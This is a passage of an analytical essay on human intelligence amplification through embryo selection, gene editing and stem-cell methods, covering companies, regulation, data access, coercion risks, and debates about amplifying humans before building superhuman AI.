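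Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells matter mainly because they would allow repeated selection. Laboratory staff would pick the best embryo in a batch, take stem cells from it, grow those into eggs or sperm, combine them with cells from another selected embryo, and start again. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Carl Shulman with first describing the technique in its current form in 2009. Shulman later developed it with Bostrom, partly while a research fellow at MIRI, an AI safety institute with close ties to the rationalist community (MIRI, *New Paper*, 2013). They expected a single round of selection to have significant but not drastic effects, and thought stem-cell eggs and sperm could allow very large ones.

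At 7 points a round, five rounds would add 35 points without anyone having to grow up between rounds. But to avoid inbreeding, each round has to bring in an unrelated line, so an embryo from the fifth round would have 32 genetic founders. A couple who were two of those founders would supply about a sixteenth of the child's DNA. Most parents want a child who is more closely related to them than that, though a government might not care. The philosopher Robert Sparrow calls the technique "in vitro eugenics" in an abstract reproduced in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

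Chromosome selection would keep the child related to both parents. Each parent has 22 pairs of ordinary chromosomes and passes on roughly one from each pair. If a laboratory could choose the better chromosome every time, the embryo would inherit all 44 better chromosomes. An ordinary embryo has about one chance in 18 trillion of doing so. By a rough calculation that ignores segment swapping between paired chromosomes, the gain would be about five times s, compared with 1.54 times s for the best of ten embryos. With Nucleus's claimed accuracy, the larger gain would be about 24 points.

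Another method, which tsvibt calls iterated meiotic selection, would put cells in a dish through repeated rounds of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm. tsvibt estimates that this could raise a genome's score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000, if someone learns to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in culture. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with it, which tsvibt rounds down to a third. Ten standard deviations on the score therefore become 3.3 on IQ, which gives the overview's estimate of 50 points. The calculation assumes that small genetic effects keep adding up far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived, which no one can test in advance.

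Biologists have completed few of these steps in humans. Researchers in Japan have raised healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has done this in humans. A news item listed in *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* describes early precursors of human sperm grown from reprogrammed cells in a mouse system. The median forecaster on Metaculus, a prediction site, once expected the first human birth from such cells by 2033, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Repeated selection and chromosome selection have produced no children.

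In tsvibt's view, the main bottleneck is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that help determine which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm carry particular patterns of these marks, and an embryo with the wrong pattern may not develop properly. Scientists don't fully know what the right pattern is or how to put it on a lab-grown cell. A mistake would harm a child, perhaps in ways that take years to appear, so one healthy birth would not show that the method is safe.

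### Editing embryos and editing adults

The pseudonymous LessWrong writers GeneSmith and kman have argued for changing the variants directly. In 2023 they proposed editing the brain cells of living adults, and in 2025 they argued for editing the genomes of future children. Editing is attractive because 200 useful edits should have about twice the effect of 100, while the gain from selection flattens out as the number of embryos grows.

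It is hard to know which edits are useful. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so an association study may find that a stretch goes with higher scores without showing which variant in it is responsible. That doesn't matter for selection, because an embryo gets the whole stretch, but changing the wrong letter in an edit brings no gain. Suppose each correct edit adds a fifth of a point and half the edits are correct. A gain of 30 points then takes 300 edits. If each edit also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing serious damage elsewhere in the genome, the chance of at least one such accident is 26 per cent.

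Editing stem cells would reduce this danger, because a laboratory could grow many edited cells, sequence them and throw away the damaged ones. It would then have to turn a good cell into an embryo, which brings back the epigenomic problem.

Both single edits in humans and multiple edits in animals have been done, but not the combination. [S] 

In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the births of children from embryos in which he had edited a single gene. The company eGenesis has produced pigs with 69 edits, for use as organ donors, by editing cells and cloning them. Most of those edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, which is easier than making hundreds of different changes. Jonathan Anomaly, a co-founder of Herasight, thinks editing many places at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*.

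Editing adults would avoid both the epigenomic problem and the wait for a child to grow up, but the edits would have to reach a very large number of brain cells, and many cells would receive none. tsvibt adds that editors damage DNA, that many of the relevant genes are no longer active in adults, and that some periods of learning are over. For these reasons, tsvibt puts a ceiling on adult editing, though a gain at that ceiling would still be strong.

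### Who controls the technology in 2026

A small group of American companies sells embryo scores. Nucleus has raised about $32 million from backers including Founders Fund, the venture firm of Peter Thiel, who also funded Leverage. Tim Draper's venture firm has backed Herasight, according to Vesti.bg. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) lists height, longevity and IQ among the traits Herasight screens for. Heliospect Genomics also sells IQ predictions. Orchid emphasises screening for disease and denies screening for intelligence.

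The more powerful methods have wealthy backers too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has invested in Conception, which is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs. He and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, have also backed Preventive, a start-up that studies embryo editing and says it aims to prevent disease. If these companies succeed, a few technology investors will own part of the means to raise intelligence substantially, though investing doesn't by itself let them decide who uses the technology.

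The scores give the companies little control. Anyone can download the public score that tsvibt cites, and by the table's figures it is less than two points worse than Nucleus's private one. Companies could still mislead customers about what they sell. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* criticizes how little compels them to reveal which studies their services rely on.

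Clinics make, store and transfer the embryos, a role that is hard to copy. Their control over information is weaker than it was. Herasight's *ImputePGTA* announces a technique that reconstructs each embryo's genome from the parents' DNA and the data from a routine chromosome test, so a couple can get scores even if their clinic doesn't offer them. But they still need a clinic to transfer the embryo they choose.

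British law therefore focuses on the clinic. It permits embryo testing only for listed purposes, and polygenic screening isn't one of them. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that couples at British clinics were sending embryo data to Herasight, and an embryologist described "legal and ethical confusion". In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*, Thompson, who heads the British fertility regulator, rejects the idea that this is a loophole. He writes that a clinician who acts on a patient's preference based on polygenic results is breaking the law, wherever the analysis took place. Patients also have no automatic right to their embryos' raw data. The rule looks hard to enforce against a couple who already have the data and just ask for a particular embryo.

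In the United States, parents may legally choose an embryo by its predicted IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine has concluded that clinics should not use polygenic screening yet, but its advice isn't law. Editing is more tightly restricted. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In China, a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison after he created the first gene-edited babies. Such laws only stop clinics within one country, so a company could move to another.

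### The dispute over UK Biobank

Association studies need very large databases, but the people who run those databases have limited control over what others do with the results, as a dispute over UK Biobank shows. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health information from 500,000 volunteers, gave the company Heliospect access in June 2023. The campaign group Hope not Hate, which had sent an undercover reporter to meet Heliospect's staff, objected in *Access to UK Biobank* (2024).

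One objection is that the consent form told volunteers their data would support research to improve "the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of illness, and the promotion of health", and a low predicted IQ isn't an illness. Another is that Heliospect was using British data to offer a service that British clinics aren't allowed to provide. UK Biobank replied that the company had obtained access in the approved way, for pre-implantation screening in the United States, and that this was entirely consistent with its conditions.

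Hope not Hate has the stronger argument on consent. Screening embryos for breast cancer plausibly fits what the volunteers agreed to, but many would be surprised to learn that they had helped strangers choose cleverer children. The point about British law is weaker, since medical knowledge is shared across borders and few people would want to prevent that.

Changing the policy now would achieve little. UK Biobank could cut off Heliospect's access to individual records, but a finished polygenic score is just a list of variants and weights, and the company would still know it. Other companies can build scores from the published results of association studies without seeing anyone's records. A database holder can therefore slow down the first company to build a good score but can do little to stop later ones.

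It also cannot fully control the records. UK Biobank (2026) describes three cases in which people exported participants' data, without names, and offered it on a Chinese online marketplace. In one of them, a temporary employee at a hospital had used a registered researcher's account. American databases have had similar trouble. The New York Times' *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (2026) counted at least 63 lapses since 2007 involving databases that the National Institutes of Health controls. The ABCD Study, which collected the children's data, says the people who misused it gave misleading information when they applied for access.

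The NIH now requires stricter security for genomic data. In *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, Michelman (2026) reports that the rules have delayed the work of ordinary scientists, including a psychologist who studies how children's brains develop.

### Coercion by a state

Governments sterilised large numbers of people in the twentieth century without polygenic scores, so a state doesn't need this technology to control who has children. Compulsory embryo selection would be cumbersome, because officials would have to put women through hormone injections and egg collection, then wait about 20 years for an average gain of a few IQ points.

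Governments and insurers are more likely to pressure parents into embryo screening than to force them. They could pay for screening and then refuse to cover the care of children whose parents had declined it. Parents would still have the legal right to decline, but poorer ones would have little choice.

Eggs grown from stem cells would make coercion easier, because a state could produce them from a blood sample instead of needing a willing egg donor. It could then breed from a few favoured people without their consent. It would still need women to carry the pregnancies and families or institutions to bring up the children.

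### Parents who want a child for a cause

Rationalists who argue for strong amplification want the resulting children to work out how humanity should handle AGI, a job chosen for them before they are born. A child who grew up knowing this might not feel free to become a musician instead. Parents have long pushed children into family firms and religious orders, but a couple who had paid for a genius and believed the world's survival depended on geniuses would have an unusually strong reason to push.

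Leverage's members were adults who had chosen to join, and even they could find it hard to leave. A child depends on parents for far more and can't leave. tsvibt acknowledges that the baby can't consent, but answers that parents could also choose a genome that makes the child exceptionally healthy and sane. Good health would benefit the child but wouldn't protect them from their parents' expectations. With present methods those expectations would often be wrong, since about a quarter of the children in Karavani and colleagues' example would have below-average IQs.

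Such children are also unreliable for someone who wants power. Nobody knows how to select for loyalty to a particular cause, and clever teenagers can reject their parents' cause.

### Unequal access

Embryo screening is expensive. One woman paid Nucleus about $10,000 to screen her embryos, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, and Herasight charges $50,000 to assess an unlimited number. City News Service reports that a full cycle, from sequencing to selection, costs $50,000 to $200,000 and that most customers are wealthy people in the technology industry.

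Genetic testing of embryos is getting cheaper. GenEmbryomics and Genomic Prediction (2026) announced a test that sequences an embryo's genome for under $500, though it doesn't yet include polygenic scores for clinical use. IVF itself is still expensive and unpleasant. Even free screening would be unequal, because polygenic scores work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants, most of whom were European.

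How much unequal access matters depends on the size of the gain. Suppose 5 per cent of children get 7 extra IQ points and are otherwise average. They would make up about 18 per cent of everyone with an IQ above 145, which is unfair but leaves most people at that level outside the group. If only 1 per cent of children got 50 extra points, they would make up more than 80 per cent of everyone above 145. If their parents were all rich, high ability could become almost a hereditary privilege within a single generation.

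Those children might then pay for better methods for their own children, so the gap could widen with each generation. The gap would widen slowly enough for voters to notice and respond, for example by paying for everyone's treatment, unless the enhanced minority already dominated politics.

### Traits that would suit a ruler

A ruler might care more about obedience than intelligence. Researchers have already built some disturbing genetic scores. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* mentions scores for criminality and same-sex behaviour alongside those for intelligence and height. A government hostile to gay people could try to select against them, and the attempt would damage their standing in society even if the score didn't work.

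Ordinary embryo selection would be a weak way to produce obedient citizens. If a genetic score explained 1 per cent of the variation in obedience, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise average obedience by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and schools and propaganda can surely do more. A strong method that raised the same score by ten standard deviations would raise obedience by a full standard deviation, because the score's correlation with obedience would be 0.1.

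A ruler who wanted to select embryos for obedience as well as intelligence would first need to measure obedience in several hundred thousand people. A government with a national DNA database and compulsory schooling could do this. Adding obedience would also reduce the gain in intelligence. If a laboratory gives equal weight to two unrelated traits, each gains only about 71 per cent of what it would gain alone. A ruler could accept that loss, but parents who saw the full score might not, which is a good reason to make companies and governments publish what their scores select for.

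### Why a small group would struggle to do it secretly

A selected embryo takes about 20 years to become an adult who can do research or run a campaign, whereas a drug can work within hours and a training method within weeks. A small group with a secret method would have to stay together, solvent and undetected for all that time. Leverage lasted eight and a half years, and by the end its researchers were keeping secrets from one another.

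The delay also erodes any lead. If rivals rediscover the method five years later, their children will be 15 when the first group's are 20, and most of the advantage will last only a few years. The founders will be two decades older by the time the first children reach 20, and their own intelligence will not have increased.

Reprogenetics also involves many people outside the group's control. Embryologists, doctors, nurses and laboratory technicians would each see part of the work and could reveal it, whereas a training method needs only a teacher and a room. The children would also be evidence, because anyone with a saliva sample and a public polygenic score could identify a child who scored ten standard deviations above the average. A single round of embryo selection would leave no such trace, but it would also give the group very little power.

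States can keep the secret more easily. They can run their own clinics, punish staff who talk and fund a project for decades, as they have done with nuclear weapons. But a dictator would still have to invest in people who would reach adulthood under a successor.

Editing adult brains would remove most of these protections. If it worked, it might take effect within months or a few years, in people the group had already chosen and trusted. It would require a laboratory to make the editing material and someone qualified to give it, but ordinary vaccines have the same requirements.

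## The proposal to amplify human intelligence before building superhuman AI

Many of the rationalists who support embryo selection and gene editing hope the resulting children will solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI far more capable than any human to pursue goals that are good for people. They think nobody alive knows how to do this, so they propose amplifying human intelligence first and building superhuman AI later, if at all.

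### How the argument changed between 2008 and 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky now favours this order but originally opposed it. In a 2008 book chapter on AI as a global risk, he wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a "Friendly AI", his term for one with good goals, before anyone else got the chance, but that he would not slow his own work to wait for them. He reasoned that if AI is much harder than enhancement, enhanced people will come first anyway, and early work on Friendly AI does no harm. If AI is much easier, other people will build it first and "the wait could be fatal". Waiting could help only in a narrow range between these two cases.

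He compared enhancing a brain to inflating a bird to the size of an airliner, when it might be easier to build the airliner. He also thought enhancement had its own serious safety problems. He wasn't confident about any of this, and said he might switch jobs if someone found an enhancement technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

In 2011, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, argued on LessWrong for enhancing human intelligence before building superhuman AI. He thought there must be a level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a safe superhuman AI. People today, he argued, seem at best just clever enough to build an unsafe one, and it would be surprising if both tasks needed the same ability. He suggested investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many people with IQs of 180 or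 more, while trying to delay AI until they grew up.

This exposes a gap in Yudkowsky's 2008 reasoning, which compared enhancement with AI in general. If an unsafe AI is about as hard to build as an enhanced person, and a safe AI is much harder, then work on safe AI can do harm across a wide range of cases, because it takes effort away from enhancement and may help unsafe AI arrive first. Justin Shovelain, who helped with Leverage's survey that year, had separately circulated a document in favour of enhancement first. He told Wei Dai that most of its two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed.

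Wei Dai also suggested that the risk of accidentally building an unsafe AI first rises with the builders' intelligence and then falls, because people of low ability can't build one and people of very high ability would see the danger or avoid it. Nobody knows where the risk peaks, but if he was right, weak amplification methods could be worse than none. A gain of ten points might move today's researchers closer to the peak, while only a much larger gain would take them past it.

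In his 2014 book Superintelligence, Nick Bostrom accepted that enhancement would speed up AI research along with everything else. He thought it would help most with problems that people must solve by foresight because they can't learn from failure, such as controlling a superhuman AI.

By April 2023, Yudkowsky was recommending human augmentation himself. According to tsvibt, he sees it as a main way out, perhaps the main one, once people have temporarily delayed AGI, and he hopes the enhanced people will solve alignment. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI and treats augmentation as a way to use the time the halt would provide.

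In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted to press on with safe AI, though he said a good enough method of enhancing human intelligence would change his plans. By 2023 he wanted everyone to stop, and he now accepts something close to Wei Dai's premise that safe AI is too hard for people today.

tsvibt gives Yudkowsky's support as one reason to favour amplification. It is a weak one, because anybody who simply deferred to Yudkowsky would have held opposite views in 2008 and 2023. *The problem of graceful deference* describes a related cost. Yudkowsky had a strong early influence on the people working to reduce the risk from AI, and one effect seems to have been that they put too much into technical research. Agreement among people who learned the subject from him adds little to his own opinion.

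### Why cleverer people might make AI safer

The stronger part of tsvibt's case, published in November 2025, is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. The difference is larger with AGI. Someone who only wants to build an AGI can fail many times and learn from each failure, but someone who wants to build a safe one may get a single attempt, because the first serious mistake could kill everyone. People have to solve such a problem by thinking rather than by trial and error, so greater intelligence should help safety more than it helps recklessness.

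Persson and Savulescu started from almost the same premise, that it is easier to cause harm than to do good, and concluded that cognitive enhancement was dangerous. A rough calculation shows how both conclusions are possible. Suppose that building an unsafe AGI takes an IQ of 145 and building a safe one takes 175. Suppose also that the world's 8.1 billion people have an average IQ of 100, and that an amplification method raises everyone's IQ by 15 points.

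| Ability | People before | People after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could build an unsafe AGI (145) | 11 million | 184 million | 17 times |
| Could build a safe AGI (175) | 2,300 | 257,000 | 110 times |

The number of people who could build the safe kind grows proportionally much faster. But the method also creates 173 million more people who could build the unsafe kind, and one of them may be enough to cause a disaster. For a weapon that almost nobody can make today, these extra people are the main danger, and Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument. If AI companies are going to build an unsafe AGI anyway, the extra people affect when disaster happens more than whether it happens, and the increase in the second row matters more. tsvibt's argument therefore depends on believing that disaster is already likely.

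tsvibt also expects enhancement to reduce the motive for building AGI. AI developers promise cures, cheap energy and general abundance, and those promises would be less tempting if millions of geniuses were already delivering the same things. A 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help concedes that this effect is probably not very large, since many developers presumably want money, power or status. It would also come late. A child born next year won't cure anything for two decades, so in the meantime only the prospect of abundance could discourage a developer.

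Another hope is that cleverer AI researchers would recognise the danger themselves. Clever people can deceive themselves too, but tsvibt thinks self-deception is harder when a danger feels concrete and near. People rarely jump off a roof sincerely believing they can fly, and a good enough understanding of AGI might make its dangers feel just as real. Today's researchers can also dismiss critics as less able than themselves, which would be harder if many obviously cleverer people told them to stop.

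This works only if the enhanced people agree with tsvibt about the danger. If most of them decided that AGI was safe, their prestige would push researchers and the public toward that view. tsvibt would say they're unlikely to decide this because it is false, but that gives no reassurance to someone who thinks AGI might be safe.

Who gets the method matters a good deal. tsvibt argues that societies usually rely on a moral majority to restrain the few people who would do something dangerous. If only a small group has the method, it may escape that restraint, whereas if everyone can have it, the majority also becomes better at finding and stopping the few. Wide access therefore has a real advantage, provided the majority uses its new ability to govern.

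tsvibt answers several objections in the same way. If society steers clever people into dangerous research, then fixing society is a hard problem and needs more clever people. If the world is short of wisdom, then wisdom is a difficult mental task too. tsvibt even doubts the sincerity of people who think that making humans more capable would end badly but don't spend their time finding out why. That is unfair, because a person can see a problem without having any idea how to fix it. The reply also assumes that the new brainpower will repair society before it does the damage.

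### Why they might make it more dangerous

In January 2026 tsvibt published the opposing case, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a search for anything that might show amplification to be a mistake. tsvibt doesn't believe all the arguments, but says some of them "give me some real pause".

Several depend on a distinction between two kinds of AI research. Large-scale research takes ideas that already work and applies far more computing power and money to them. Speculative research looks for new ideas, often with only an ordinary computer and conversation. Governments can find a large data centre by its demand for electricity and chips, but they may not be able to define speculative research, let alone detect it.

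Amplification would speed up speculative research most, because that research depends on difficult ideas. Speculative research would probably also attract many of the enhanced people, since it is technical, ambitious and possible to do alone. tsvibt thinks large-scale research is more likely to trigger a sudden leap in AI at any given moment, while speculative research brings AGI closer over the long run. Strong amplification is a long-run project, so its effect on speculative research matters more than its effect on large-scale research.

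Large-scale research would gain in other ways. Companies have the money and status to recruit enhanced people, and young people are already joining them despite many public warnings about extinction. High salaries could also attract enhanced people who grew up hearing those warnings.

Alignment research may gain less than capabilities research from the same increase in ability. Many developers can work in parallel to make a system more capable, trying many things, seeing quickly what works and combining their improvements. In alignment, by tsvibt's account, the most important problems appear only in systems that don't exist yet, and progress often means discovering why a whole class of solutions can't work. Newcomers have to learn most of these constraints before starting, so a larger group of researchers will tend to repeat one another's work.

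tsvibt adds that alignment depends more on patience, humility and good judgement, which IQ measures poorly. If these limit the work, faster problem-solving has a limited effect. Suppose a share f of a job is pure problem-solving and enhanced people do that part four times as fast. The whole job then goes 1/((1 − f) + f/4) times as fast. The shares below are invented, but they follow tsvibt in putting speculative AI research above large-scale research, and both above alignment and regulation.

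| Work | Share that is problem-solving | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative AI research | 90% | 3.1 times |
| Large-scale AI research | 50% | 1.6 times |
| Alignment research | 30% | 1.3 times |
| Persuading the public and passing laws | 10% | 1.1 times |

On these figures, alignment loses a little ground to the large AI companies and a great deal to the lone theorists.

Even an equal speedup of alignment and AI research would not be enough if alignment is already behind. If a safe AGI needs 40 more years of work at today's speed and an unsafe one needs 20, doubling both speeds cuts these to 20 and 10. The unsafe system still comes first, and ten years sooner than before. With these numbers, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as AI research for the safe system to come first. If AI research were legally halted, however, any speedup in alignment research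 would be worth having.

Regulators could fall behind too. The last row of the table is low because lawmakers need time to hear and absorb the arguments and negotiate, and a new idea does little to shorten that. If the method is reprogenetics, it will enhance hardly anyone already alive, so most of the officials who have to regulate the first enhanced researchers will be unenhanced. tsvibt expects a threshold, as with tax evasion or pirated films, beyond which the people trying to restrain researchers can't keep up with them. A political fight over enhancement itself would make this worse by taking up the same officials' attention.

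The danger most relevant to control arises even if nobody keeps the method secret. The first large group of enhanced people, who would have great influence without controlling anything, might form a close community, trust one another's judgement and reach the same wrong conclusion about AGI. Suppose each of nine experts has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about whether a system is safe. If they think independently, a majority will be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. If they all think alike, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, and outsiders will find their unanimity more convincing than a split vote.

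Secrecy between countries could cause a different problem. tsvibt suggests that a government might hurry to build AGI if a rival was enhancing its people and keeping the method secret. It would have good reason to choose AI, because its own enhancement programme would take about 20 years to produce its first adults. But governments and companies already have strong reasons to race for AGI, so a rival's enhancement programme might not add much pressure.

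The broadest worry is that amplification would increase people's ability without increasing their wisdom. tsvibt imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. The child would do little harm if it also gained an adult's self-control, but strength alone would be disastrous. One commenter called this the strongest argument against amplification, because researchers will aim at what they can measure, and there are IQ tests but no accepted test of wisdom. tsvibt accepts that measurement is a problem and would like to work on a test. But the analogy depends on wisdom and intelligence being as separate as strength and self-control, and nobody has shown that for people far above the present range of intelligence.

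*HIA and X-risk part 2* also includes the arguments that parents who ignore the objections to enhancement may be reckless and pass that trait on, and that persecution could make enhanced children resentful. Both are guesses about people who don't exist. The argument that nobody can predict the effects of amplification and that most large changes are bad is even weaker, because it would count against nearly every important invention.

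The arguments about speculative research and slow regulators are the strongest, because they hold even if the enhanced people are as decent and sensible as everyone else. The argument about alignment would be as strong if tsvibt were right about what alignment research needs, but researchers disagree about that. Those who think they can learn a lot from experiments on existing AI systems would expect alignment to benefit from extra researchers much as other technical fields do.

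### The clever people who already exist

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objected that almost none of the people with IQs above 145, whom the commenter estimated at about 11 million, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Ten years ago one could say that they hadn't thought about it, but that excuse is much weaker now. The commenter inferred that the ability to see which problems matter and act on them must have surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, amplification would do little to increase that ability, which is what humanity most lacks, and might create more and harder problems.

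Another commenter pointed out that 11 million is too high, because it applies the average of the richest and healthiest countries to the whole world. The first commenter's revised estimates, from AI models, ranged from one million to about 7.5 million. The objection is just as strong with these lower numbers.

In reply, tsvibt expected to still consider amplification very valuable. But tsvibt said the objection made it more valuable to learn how to influence other traits, through good parenting or perhaps reprogenetics, and to build a community where enhanced children could grow up among people who reason and act well together.

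The small number of very clever people working on AI risk is a weaker objection to the proposal than it seems. The *FAQ* uses 3,000 as a rough figure for the number of people working on AI safety. If a tenth of them have IQs above 145, they make up one in 25,000 of the 7.5 million people at that level, while the other 2,700 make up one in three million of everyone else. On these guesses, people with IQs above 145 are about 120 times as likely as others to work on AI safety. If only a hundredth of the 3,000 have IQs that high, they are still about 11 times as likely.

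But very clever people are also more likely than others to build AI. If ten of them join AI companies for every one who works on safety, having ten times as many clever people would multiply both groups by ten. The commenter is right that more intelligence alone does not change that ratio. Enhanced people would have to choose differently from today's clever people, and the best reason to expect that would be a change in incentives before they grow up.

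### Whether AGI will come too soon

The most common practical objection is that enhanced children will grow up too late. The *FAQ* concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. But it claims that having the solution in 40 years instead of 50 is still worth a lot to anyone unsure when AGI will arrive.

The argument is simple arithmetic. If AGI has a constant probability h of arriving in any year, the chance that it has not arrived after T years is (1 − h)^T. Suppose AGI before the solution means extinction and AGI after it is safe. A solution in year 40 instead of year 50 then saves the world only if AGI would have arrived between those dates, and the chance of that is

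(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50.

The *FAQ* gives the answers for 5 and 10 per cent. The table adds a slower and a faster case, and a solution that moves from year 40 to year 30.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI within about | Risk removed, year 50 to 40 | Risk removed, year 40 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 8.2 points | 10.0 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2 points | 8.6 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |
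| 20% | 3 years | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |

Reducing extinction risk by a percentage point is very valuable, so the claim holds in the first three rows. It fails in the last row because AGI will almost certainly have arrived before either date.

Uncertainty about the yearly chance of AGI also strengthens the claim. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 2 per cent would believe that AGI will probably arrive within nine years. Yet moving the solution from year 50 to year 40 would still reduce their estimate of the risk by about 4 percentage points, almost entirely because the true figure might be 2 per cent. Someone certain that the yearly chance was 10 per cent would have a similar median date, but the reduction would be only 1 point. The value of amplification therefore depends more on how much weight a person gives to a long delay than on their best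 guess about when AGI will arrive.

Forecasts made in 2026 differ on whether amplification would arrive before superhuman AI. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and a system far beyond human ability 1 to 10 years later, or 6 to 30 years in total. The commenter noted that this was slower than the timelines Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, were discussing. The commenter guessed that strong amplification would take about 50 years, which would be too late on this forecast, because one lightly modified generation would have to grow up safely before anyone tried larger changes on a second.

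tsvibt is more optimistic about both dates. With something like $200 million to $1 billion, tsvibt thinks researchers could plausibly make strong reprogenetics technically possible within 5 to 10 years. Adding 20 years for the children to grow up gives 25 to 30 years, which is at the slow end of the commenter's range for superhuman AI. That leaves no time for a cautious first generation, and tsvibt expects few parents to use the method at first and regulators to get in the way.

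The *FAQ* takes a slow view of AI progress and rejects the claim that AGI has a better than 80 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years. Its main reason is that AI systems gained most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out and written down. They still need far more examples than people do to learn something, so rapid progress so far doesn't show that researchers have most of the ideas AGI requires. It also doubts that AI will greatly speed up the most important research, arguing that coding was never what held that research back.

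This argument has become harder to rely on. A commenter replied that developers now also train models on automatically graded tasks, which can produce skills that the task setters never had. The commenter noted that the leading models could already produce strong technical results, and expected the models of 2031 to be teachable enough to begin building their successors automatically. But the commenter thought this process might run slowly for many years before it led to sudden, rapid improvement. There is still room for a long delay, though less than the *FAQ* suggests.

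The calculation makes two assumptions that favour amplification. The first is that the enhanced people find a solution. If they have only a one in ten chance of doing so, the 5.2 points in the second row fall to about half a point. The second is that they don't bring AGI closer. Suppose the first enhanced adults start work in year 30 and halve the time left until a solution, from 20 years to 10. If they also raise the yearly chance of AGI from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent, the risk over those ten years is the same as it would have been over twenty at the old rate, and the benefit disappears. Roughly, then, amplification helps if it speeds up safety more than it speeds up AGI. tsvibt's second essay leaves open whether it would.

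A pause in AI development would make amplification much more useful. If governments cut the yearly chance of AGI from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the value of having a solution in year 40 instead of year 50 would rise from 1 point to about 8. The *FAQ* adds that a pause has to be put to use, and compares a pause without a long-term plan to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. In the simple model, finding a solution one year earlier is worth exactly as much as extending the pause by one year, because each removes one dangerous year.

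### Why not enhance adults instead

If time is short, enhancing adults seems better than reprogenetics. The *FAQ* agrees in principle, and its author would probably leave reprogenetics to join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to enhance adults. But the author doubts that adult methods would be any faster without such an effort.

Research on amplifying intelligence in adults could easily take decades. Reprogenetics can rely on association studies, but nobody has comparable data on changes to adult brains. A researcher who tried a treatment on one volunteer might wait a year for a single result, and would need a test that the volunteer couldn't get better at just by practising. Animal studies can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy or mathematics. A brain implant might need several rounds of development, each lasting years, before it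 had enough connections to make a large difference.

These are good reasons for doubt, but they concern how long the research would take, not how long a finished method would take to work. Even once developed, reprogenetics would be slow to take effect, which makes it hard for a small group to exploit but also a poor answer to AI that is ten years away. The sooner people expect AGI, the more they will want a method that works quickly on adults, which is the kind a small group could most easily use to get ahead.

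### Who is paying for it

Support for this work is small but has become more organised. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to reduce long-term risks, opened a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" and estimated that it would distribute $2–4 million. The money comes from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom one hostile commentary also named as a funder of Leverage. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

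The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists two other special themes for the year, climate change and animal welfare, each with the same budget as enhancement. Enhancement gets about a tenth of the $20–40 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute in 2026. The final sum could be larger, as the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that the previous year's recommendations reached $34.33 million against an estimate of $10–20 million.

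Even $4 million is 2 per cent of tsvibt's lower figure for making strong reprogenetics possible, and 0.4 per cent of the higher one. It could pay for some early research and a few plans. The *FAQ* treats the shortage of money and people as a reason to join, and asks whether the reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up amplification. An early recruit usually makes more difference than a late one, but only if the field can succeed in time.

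Yudkowsky wants a few people clever enough to solve alignment, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's reason for the round was its hope that enhancement will let humans "keep pace with AI" economically. The fund's goal is much harder, because developers can release a better AI model every few months and copy it at will, while a better generation of people takes decades.

Because so few people are involved, a few of them have a lot of influence over which methods get built. tsvibt, one of the recommenders who together assess the round's applications, has declared a preference for reprogenetics and strong gains. The Survival and Flourishing Fund invites research on the ethics of enhancement as well as on the technology. It also accepts applications from companies, and may take a share in a company instead of making a grant. It may require stricter commitments to open-source development from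 companies outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, but it attributes this to American charity law, not to the danger that a company might keep a successful method to itself.

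## AI assistants and brain implants that a company supplies and can withdraw

A person who learns a memory technique keeps it, and a child born with an edited genome keeps the edit. The benefit of an AI assistant, by contrast, depends on a product that runs on a company's computers. The company can see what customers do with it, change how it behaves, raise the price or end the service. Engelbart's researchers built and ran their own amplifier, so they did not have to worry about a supplier.

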